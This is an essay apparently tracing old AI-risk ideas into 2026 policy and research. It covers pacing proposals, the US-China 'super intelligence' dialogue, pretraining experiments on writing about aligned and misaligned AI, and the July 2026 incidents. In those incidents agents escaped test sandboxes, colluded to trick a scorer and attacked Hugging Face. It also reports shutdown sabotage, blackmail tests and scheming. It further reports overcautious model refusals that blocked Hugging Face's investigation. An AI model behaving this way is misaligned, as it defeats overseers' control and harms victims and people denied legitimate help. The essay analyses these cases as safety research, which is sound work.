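In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (the use of AI to build AI). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

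To "pace" AI development is to let it continue at a speed somebody has chosen. "Safety", by contrast, is a condition that a machine may or may not meet, and a "pause" is a stop. The people who asked for a pause in 2023 had to explain what would happen when it ended. Those who describe the problem as one of pace assume that more powerful machines are coming, that the speed of development is the dangerous part, and that a small number of governments and companies could control that speed.

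In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The effect of the wait depends on how fast AI is already moving. Suppose a company takes *g* days to build each new generation, and the rule adds a wait of *w* days during which no work on the next one gets done. Its speed falls to a fraction

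*g* ÷ (*g* + *w*)

of what it was. With a 90-day wait, a company that needs a year per generation keeps 80 percent of its speed. One whose machines have cut the time to 30 days keeps only 25 percent. However fast the machines become, they can't get through more than about four generations a year, or six if the wait is 60 days. Good's explosion requires each step to come sooner than the last, and this rule puts a floor under the length of a step.

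The calculation overstates the delay, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much stronger" model. But the calculation shows that the proposal is meant for a future in which AI has begun to speed up its own development, where the wait would matter a great deal. If AI instead improves at a steady, human pace, the wait would slow progress little and have little effect.

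David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. He has a case, because Anthropic is among the leaders and a rich laboratory can afford tests and assessments that might put a small competitor out of business. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would mainly restrict whoever had the strongest model. A company's interest in a rule also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Legislators could address the objection by exempting small developers or having someone other than the laboratories write the tests.

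Advocates of pacing propose an agreement with China to answer Vinge's objection that a law only lets somebody else build the machine first. Amodei argued that regulation would need American and Chinese cooperation, but he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Those two aims are hard to pursue together, because the Chinese government will question an offer to cooperate if it knows about the second aim.

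At first, leaders in both the United States and China dismissed warnings about AI as attempts to help the other country. Trump called fears about human survival a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

### An agreement in two vocabularies

Within weeks the tone had softened. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, the next by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Governments at Bletchley had agreed to study potential harms, whereas this channel is for incidents that have already happened. Several had occurred before the visit, including one in June in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission.

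The US and Chinese governments used different names for the subject of their dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)" in *Urgent* (2026).

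Four days after the visit, Trump made the change official with an executive order requiring every federal agency to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports and websites (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The White House said that current systems far exceed what people had in mind when they coined the older term. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts found the new term more aspirational than accurate.

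The order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition applies regardless of how capable the machine is, so Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s would qualify. Legal definitions remain unchanged for now, as Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?*, so the order changes what officials write but not their powers.

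Even so, the new usage has made it harder to warn about superintelligence in the older sense. The same week Giella was writing, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the executive branch's new definition, that ban would cover spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the high bar the word used to imply, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with the change, though half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about super intelligence still have "AI" in their names. Trump himself has not entirely dropped the older meaning. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said in early December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

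Even if both sides had written "AI", another vocabulary problem would have remained. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, much as the German *Sicherheit* does. Chinese writers can add words to distinguish the two, but they don't have to. A translator could reasonably give "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" the same Chinese name, which would hide Kyle's renaming from Chinese readers. Someone translating *anquan* into English has to choose between the two meanings, and may make a Chinese official who meant both sound worried only about accidents or only about spies.

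*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (roughly, "jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI"), a 2026 China Economic Net commentary on the new dialogue, welcomes the talks as a way to manage *anquan* risks and calls for systems that are *anquan* and controllable. That passage lists malicious use separately, so "safe" is probably a better translation than "secure". Elsewhere the commentary refers to a barrier to protect the *anquan* development of AI worldwide, where either English word would fit. The risks it describes as spreading include false information, leaks of private data, entrenched algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse.

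This is closer to the wide agenda of the first British institute than to the narrower one of 2025. The commentary's basic principle, that AI should be "controlled by people and serve people", could easily have appeared in the Bletchley text. It does not specify which people, a question at least as pressing in a one-party state as it was for MIRI's "operators".

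## Experiments on models trained on writing about AI

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about dangerous AI, from film scripts to safety research. The expectations in that writing might therefore affect the models as well as the people who build and regulate them.

Novelists, screenwriters and safety researchers have all written scenes in which an engineer is about to shut down an AI, and in many of them the AI fights back. A model that is told it is in this situation could predict the same ending and, if it has access to email and files, do real harm.

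Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) and urged laboratories to test for it. Other writers had explored similar ideas since at least 2022. Self-fulfilling misalignment would be an unusually direct kind of performative expectation, because the forecast could help cause what it predicts without first changing what any person does.

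The early evidence was mixed. Turner cited a study that identified the training texts that had most influenced a model's answer about wanting to stay functional. The most influential was a script involving HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter pointed out that the second most influential was a scene in which a man dying of thirst faces a snake, so the model could have learned about self-preservation without any stories about AI.

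In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained one copy of Claude on invented articles in which Claude constantly cheats to raise its score, and another on articles about an honest Claude. The first copy then cheated more than the second, but ordinary further training removed most of the effect, as the AI Futures Project recounts in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

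### Four models and 4,174 questions

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by training four models from scratch, varying only the writing about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary text, mostly from the web.
- The filtered model learned from the same text after the team had removed most of the documents about AI. The filter flagged 9.3 percent of the main training text, and the team filled the gap by repeating some of the rest.
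- The third model learned from ordinary text plus documents in which AIs misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of the total.
- The fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same amount of material in which AIs behave well.

Other language models wrote the added documents in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, film plots and passages of science fiction.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from blog posts, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*, and the added documents covered the same scenarios. It wrote the other 1,503 from an AI safety textbook, and the team added no documents for these.

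One question is based on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI has to work out how to make its successor loyal to it. In the question, the model must design the AI that will replace it. The model can give its successor the goals its developers wrote down, although its own preferences may then disappear. The answer counts as misaligned if the model instead makes the successor loyal to the model's own values while making the successor look obedient to evaluators.

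The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the models had also gone through the same training as chat assistants and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
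| Unfiltered, plus aligned AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The fall to 9 percent is by far the clearest result. It carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after chat training. Filtering also helped, but much less.

The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is weaker. The rise from 45 to 51 percent did not appear on the textbook questions, and random guessing would produce the misaligned answer half the time. The team could train each model only once, so the six-point gap may partly be luck. After chat training, the model trained on writing about misaligned AIs did better than the unfiltered one, giving misaligned answers 21 percent of the time compared with 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

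The timing of these documents in training also matters. When the team saved the documents about misaligned AIs for the last tenth or so of training, the model chose the misaligned answer 67 percent of the time. When they made up half of a short extra stage at the very end, it did so about 74 percent of the time. After chat training, both models still chose the misaligned answer 42 or 43 percent of the time, well above the rate for the unfiltered model. Bad examples can therefore do lasting damage, but these two models were trained on a concentrated dose of them near the end, and old novels don't normally appear in training data that way.

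The filter was too broad to show which writing about AI caused the harm. It removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged, for example, a news report on a public meeting about military AI and a podcast transcript that advertised a free course on networking. The fall from 45 to 31 percent therefore came from removing nearly all discussion of AI, whether alarming, cheerful or technical.

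The team also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. On their own, these novels did surprisingly badly, helping much less than documents about the situations in the test. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and models this small may not generalize from a loyal companion in a story to a task such as designing a successor AI.

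Training on writing about well-behaved AIs also gave no lasting protection. When the team then trained all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, they all began to give harmful answers on other subjects. A model trained on such writing about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

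### From answers to actions

A model may act differently from how it answers questions. For example, it may pick the honest option in a quiz but cheat when it has a difficult program to write. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and their models were too small to carry out long tasks.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three then practised mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

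On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the two copies that had read about AI did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had not. The copy trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail test, but the one trained on bad examples scored higher on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores barely differed. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make misbehaviour easier for a model to notice, so that it could learn more quickly to avoid it.

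Anthropic had more success with different documents. In an earlier study, it had given models control of a fictional company's email. The models learned that an employee was about to shut them down and was having an affair, and some threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 did this and how to prevent it.

They concluded that the misbehavior came mostly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats and gave the model little guidance on how to behave when it could act by itself. They thought the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its original training text. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

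The team then trained older Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, and none were about blackmail. This combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training by trial and error.

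Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

These results show that training a model on writing about AI can change how it acts in a test, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories, but they did not train a model without them. Good stories might have helped even if science fiction was not the original cause.

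Anthropic's public statement was less cautious. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company said it believed the source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Leistner's (2026) later Euronews report, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, described the source more narrowly as "fictional stories online".

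The team also tried a method without stories about AI, training a model on chats in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour across three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent. Training on some 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations had reduced it only to 15 percent. Adding the AI's ethical reasoning to such examples reduced it to about 3 percent, so explaining good behaviour seems to matter more than only showing it.

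### Old texts and old ideas

The experiments show that writing about AI can directly influence an AI's behaviour. This matters for the history of ideas because the concepts Koselleck studied could change the world only through people who read them and acted. Training a language model on such writing adds a second route, although researchers have so far shown this mainly in small models or with documents they chose for the purpose.

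None of the experiments shows that Wiener, Good or Bostrom shaped the models now in use. Tice and colleagues' filter removed writing about AI from every period. The documents they added were newly written, and many drew on scenarios from recent blogs and podcasts. The results concern writing about AI in general, so they cannot distinguish the effect of a 1968 novel from that of a 2024 forum post.

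Stories that aren't about AI may also affect how models behave. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person is insulted and then begins to give subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In other experiments, models picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and more from characters at Yale or Cambridge than from those at less prestigious universities. If an assistant resembles a polite, well-educated adviser, two centuries of fiction about doctors, tutors and butlers could influence it as much as fiction about AIs like HAL does.

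Researchers could test older texts separately, but they would have to distinguish the age of a text from the age of its ideas, since a blog post from 2023 may repeat an argument from 2014. One design would compare four groups of models, each missing the same amount of text:

1. The first group learns from a collection without AI writing published before 2015.
2. The second does without AI writing published since then, matched to the first for subject and for how badly the AIs behave.
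3. The third does without text on unrelated subjects, to show the effect of losing any text at all.
4. The fourth does without recent texts that repeat the older picture of a single machine that suddenly takes over.

All the models would then get the same further training and take the same tests, including simulated jobs. If the first group behaved better than the second and third, the older texts themselves would probably be doing harm. If only the fourth group improved, the old idea would be influencing the models through later retellings. There may be too few old texts for removing them to have a measurable effect, in which case researchers could instead add new documents based on each picture of the future.

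Tice and colleagues put the cost of one of their models at about $35,000. Five training runs for each group, or 20 in all, would cost about $700,000 and give some idea of how much the results vary by chance. That is little money for a large AI company, but the runs would still test only small models.

### Should people write less about AI danger?

Some readers of *AI 2027* told its authors not to discuss such scenarios, in case doing so caused the behaviour they feared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, asked Turner to make clear that his hypothesis was no reason to stop writing about misalignment. Turner at first refused, calling it an empirical question, but later added a note recommending that developers change AI training and leave human conversations alone. He doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among trillions of training tokens.

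The figures support him. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of text about misaligned AIs to the training data, equivalent to 550,000 essays of 10,000 tokens each. This raised misaligned answers by six points on one set of questions and did not raise them on the other. A single author who decides not to publish an essay will hardly affect a model.

Documents about a particular model may be an exception. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes repeated details from fictional scenarios that Anthropic had written for an experiment on deceptive AI, including the name of an invented chicken company. But a developer that finds such a problem can remove the documents from its training text, which is far easier than persuading everyone not to publish them.

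Staying silent about the dangers of AI would also have drawbacks. People need to discuss a danger before anyone can test for it, and Tice and colleagues took their questions from published warnings. Many of their most effective documents show an AI considering the harmful option and then rejecting it, and nobody could write such documents without describing the harm.

The AI Futures Project also argues that later training shapes a model's values far more than its initial training text does. That is probably right for situations the later training covers. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the initial text matters more in situations that later training does not cover, and developers cannot foresee all of these. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) relays a warning from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may become far worse once models classify themselves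 as superhuman AIs, because people have written much more negatively about those.

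## Three old expectations traced into present tests and rules

A training experiment can show that writing about AI affects a model, but tracing how an idea from 1965 or 2008 got into a company's rules in 2026 requires documents. The link is fairly secure if the later writers cite the earlier ones, use their distinctive phrases or are the same people. Otherwise, they may have arrived at the same worry separately by thinking about the same kind of machine.

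Even a well-established link between an old expectation and a present test or rule doesn't explain why the idea lasted. People may have inherited the idea along with a vocabulary and a set of funders. If so, we would expect tests and rules to keep following the old texts even where real systems behave differently. Companies may find the idea useful, in which case we would expect them to loosen it once it starts to cost them money. Or the idea may be accurate, in which case the behaviour it predicts should appear in systems that nobody designed to show it. An idea can last for all these reasons at once.

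### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could attack software. It put AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, in test environments cut off from the internet, and left out safeguards that it applies to its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents were looking for a way to pass the tests, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

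According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, Anthropic then investigated its own models and found that several had also left test environments and broken into three organisations, as early as April. The Center reported in its next newsletter that Meta had since found similar cases.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had been helping one another cheat, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

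People with very different expectations all saw the attack as confirming theirs. Nate Soares of MIRI called it "a warning shot to not make them smarter" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Associated Press, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said it "proves a point we've long believed", that no company can solve AI safety by working in secret (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Axios, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident", meaning one that is bound to happen in a complicated system whose parts interact in unplanned ways. In these cases, experience mostly supplied new arguments for old expectations instead of correcting them, as Koselleck thought it would.

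Sam Altman may be an exception. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, reports that he said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The post describes his surprise as hard to understand in someone who had read the warnings for years.

Other critics objected to the idea of "rogue" models. Gina Neff of Cambridge University told the BBC that it looked as if OpenAI "didn't make a secure enough sandbox", or test environment (Cress (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack*). A commentator in Lawfare wrote that "the apology doubles as an advertisement", because OpenAI had presented a security failure as proof of how capable its models were.

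OpenAI's own findings support much of this criticism. One of its teams had noticed agents misbehaving in late May, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. But a weak test environment explains only how the agents got out, not why they then attacked a company. The advertising explanation also does not easily explain why OpenAI accepted the setback of putting its largest planned training run on hold.

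### The agent that resists being switched off

Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. His argument can be followed forward through these texts:

1. Bostrom made the argument more general in *Superintelligence* in 2014.
2. Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom in 2016, though they wrote mostly about a cleaning robot. Dario Amodei went on to lead Anthropic.
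3. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the document in which it names dangerous abilities and says how it will respond to them. It added research categories that included whether a model can conceal its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown (Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025)).
4. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials, according to Awesome Agents' *Models resist shutdown, $1T SaaS crash, Vera Rubin*.
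5. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force from July, the company asks developers for a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

Citations and shared authors connect the first two steps. From the third step on, the link is a close resemblance. An engineer who had never read Omohundro might write OpenAI's list after watching a model cheat for a week.

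The tests also measure something narrower than the theory describes. OpenAI and Apollo Research looked for "scheming", in which a model seems aligned while pursuing another goal. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information relevant to the task. That is a sensible substitute, because nobody can observe a hidden goal directly. But Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a plan that extends beyond the present task, and a model can hide a mistake without one.

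In July some of the agents sought resources much as Omohundro had expected. OpenAI found that they stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information because these might be useful to the group. Most of the agents also behaved somewhat like Bostrom's machine, which can never be sure it has counted its million paperclips. They already had the answers they needed but kept working for days in case the scorer rejected those answers. They had misunderstood the scorer, and the extra work did not improve their scores.

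The other drives fit the incident less well. The agents recruited "sacrificial" members, who ended their own runs to gain information for the rest, even though a machine that protects itself should not volunteer to stop. OpenAI also lists agents adopting goals from one another among the four patterns behind the incident, which a machine that guards its own goal should not do. Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical".

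A defender of Omohundro can reply that survival was only a means to an end, and that when a thousand agents share a goal, losing one of them does little to hinder it. This is a good answer, but it implies that testing whether a single model resists shutdown would have missed what happened. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of individually safe agents is often not safe. The old picture of one machine with one goal did little to prepare anyone for this problem.

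Part of this idea therefore survived because it was accurate, since the agents gathered resources without being set up to do so. Researchers probably paid so much attention to shutdown so early because they inherited the concern. The idea's usefulness to companies explains less, because a product that disables its own off switch is hard to sell.

But Omohundro may have been right for the wrong reason. He argued that these behaviours follow from having a goal, while OpenAI found that prying into the test system had become more common during training, and that training had then reinforced it. If the behaviour is a learned habit, it can be trained away, but it would tend to come back if it follows from having any goal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks agents' motives have to change, because agents will be much more capable in six months and better containment alone is a "losing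 battle" (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)).

### Machines that build better machines

Of the three expectations, the idea that AI will build better AI has the best-documented early history. Vinge discussed Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky quoted Good and took the word "Singularity" from Vinge, and Bostrom turned the argument into a formula.

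The companies took up the subject and some of its vocabulary. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-improvement". OpenAI says the last of these could create new challenges for human control. In a later policy text, it describes how it is preparing for "recursive self-improvement", a phrase Yudkowsky used in his 2008 debate with Hanson.

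Anthropic has tried to say exactly when this process would become dangerous. In March 2025 Anthropic separated two thresholds, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and a higher one for AI that could dramatically speed up progress. The July 2026 policy has a single threshold for AI research, which Anthropic will consider met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
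- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also look likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

"Doubled" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used in training normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress would be a gain of 9² = 81. If computing power still only triples in that one year, algorithms have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3³ = 27). AI that speeds up only algorithmic research must therefore triple the pace of that research to double the pace of overall progress.

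Good compared his machine with any single man. Anthropic improves on this by comparing its models with its whole research staff and measuring how fast the field moves. It also makes continuing acceleration a condition, whereas Good assumed that acceleration would continue.

METR estimated in October that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and that AI was responsible for most of the gain. That would put the company close to the second case, but the estimate is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold it is on. Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all critical work on developing AI, invest in unusually strong security, test its models' alignment and publish the results for outside review.

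Measurements like METR's suggest that this idea has lasted largely because part of it is accurate. AI does now speed up AI research, though nobody has shown that the speed-up will keep reinforcing itself for long. Usefulness to the company may explain the choice of threshold, since a company gains from telling investors that its models will soon do its research, and loses if a rule applies too early. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible, and the old entry-level threshold was roughly that. But Anthropic may also have learned that automating junior work does not set off an explosion, in which case moving the threshold was a reasonable correction.

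### One chance, or many repairs

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted the makers of the first superhuman AI to "get it right the first time", and ten years later Yampolskiy asked for machines that could prove themselves safe. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks contain a weaker version of this demand. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 also limited development and release according to risk (AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*). Both companies based their rules on what they expected models to become able to do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* points out that the company's framework appeared well before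 any model came near the abilities it described.

The evidence only partly supports a link to Yudkowsky, because the same rule could also have come from safety engineering. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it drew on a proposal by METR, an organisation in the AI safety community. But the "strong argument" Anthropic now asks for closely resembles the safety case, which engineers use for systems that have nothing to do with superintelligence. The Air Force had also decided that even the first accident with nuclear missiles was unacceptable.

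Anthropic also gives a different reason why a mistake might be irreversible. Yudkowsky expected the machine to become too powerful for anyone to correct. In Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. A model could do this with far less power, for example by influencing its successor's training.

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), make the fullest case for the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate the invention of a method from its development into products and from its diffusion, in which people and organisations slowly change how they work to use it. They argue that where mistakes are dangerous, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do.

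Their case for use and repair can be put like this:

1. AI does good or harm when somebody uses it for something, so the outcome depends on the setting as well as the model.
2. No test or proof before release can therefore settle whether a model is safe.
3. Dangerous uses spread slowly, because hospitals, courts and regulators set their own pace. People have time to find faults while these are small and to fix them.
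4. Each organisation that uses AI can also refuse it, limit it or check its work, so safety does not depend on one laboratory making no mistakes.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents this as a claim about where benefits and risks arise, not about how large AI's effects will be. The policy that follows is resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. According to a critic's summary (oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*), the argument is that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few licensed firms would give those firms more power and leave everyone else with weaker defences. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that the argument leaves room for laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

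They got a good example in July, when Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate the break-in. The models refused because their safeguards misclassified the request as an attack, so the company used an open Chinese model. Rules meant to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers had stopped a victim from using them. The damage was limited, OpenAI repaired its systems, and other companies checked theirs for the same fault, which is how learning by repair should work.

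In other respects the incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no hospital or regulator had the chance to slow it down. The two could fairly answer that giving agents tools and a connection to company systems is already a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins long before outsiders know about it. The first repair also failed. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security staff closed the route they knew about and the tests resumed, but within days the agents had found another. The team that had noticed warning signs in May had not made the signs' importance clear to the people leading the response.

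*AI is not normal technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. AI may also spread faster than they did, since a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model with one software update.

The main disagreement is over whether any mistake with AI would be beyond repair. The July incidents were repairable, and Astral Codex Ten welcomes such events as "a few extra chances", but expects a real superintelligence to avoid giving any warning. On that view, no number of successful repairs would be evidence against the claim that we get only one chance. Narayanan and Kapoor's view has the reverse problem, because a long record of repairs is weak evidence about a machine that could prevent them.

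Anthropic's version can at least be investigated by asking whether people would notice. The answer from July is not very reassuring. The investigators had six days to study more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied on AI agents to read them, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

Usefulness to companies explains more about this idea than about the other two. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its old approach with two lists, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it recommends for the whole industry. It said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be true, but Anthropic also said this situation had not yet arisen, so it loosened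 the promise before anything had tested it.

OpenAI's record is mixed. Several experts told Fortune that the July models appeared to have reached the "critical" level, at which the company had pledged to pause development (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI paused some training in August, but at the same time began to rewrite the framework that contained the pledge (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

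The demand for proof has moved into law. According to GovAI, company frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. In the United States, the proposed Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and Amodei wants the government to have a similar power over training. The AI Kill Switch Act, also a bill from the summer of 2026, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. It is based on the assumption that people will still be able to correct a mistake, so it is closer to repair than to proof.

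### Ideas that fell away

Some of the old futures have almost no place in current rules. None of these frameworks includes a plan to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and build an AI that acts on the answer. Yudkowsky had wanted programmers to be able to stop that process but not steer it. Anthropic steers Claude with a public constitution that the company writes itself.

The same people, with the same funders, championed the ideas of extrapolated volition and an intelligence explosion, but only the second became a threshold. This is evidence that inheritance does not fully explain which ideas survived. Extrapolated volition was a proposal, so events could not confirm it as they could a forecast. No company could test for it or sell it, and its supporters came to think it was too difficult for the first powerful systems.

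The expectation that a small team would build advanced AI in secret has partly held. Large, competing companies with many investors now build the most capable models, but much of the riskiest work still happens out of public view. In August 2026, the White House told AI companies about a new framework for testing their models but did not plan to publish it.

### What the old vocabulary made hard to see

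The older texts mostly describe a machine that acts against people's wishes. Emotional dependence on a chatbot does not fit that description easily, because the chatbot may be doing what its user asks. A test for shutdown resistance checks whether the machine interferes with its off switch, so it does not detect whether a lonely person cannot bear to use that switch. Weizenbaum saw early signs of such dependence in the 1960s, when his secretary asked to be alone with ELIZA, but his work belonged to a different line of criticism.

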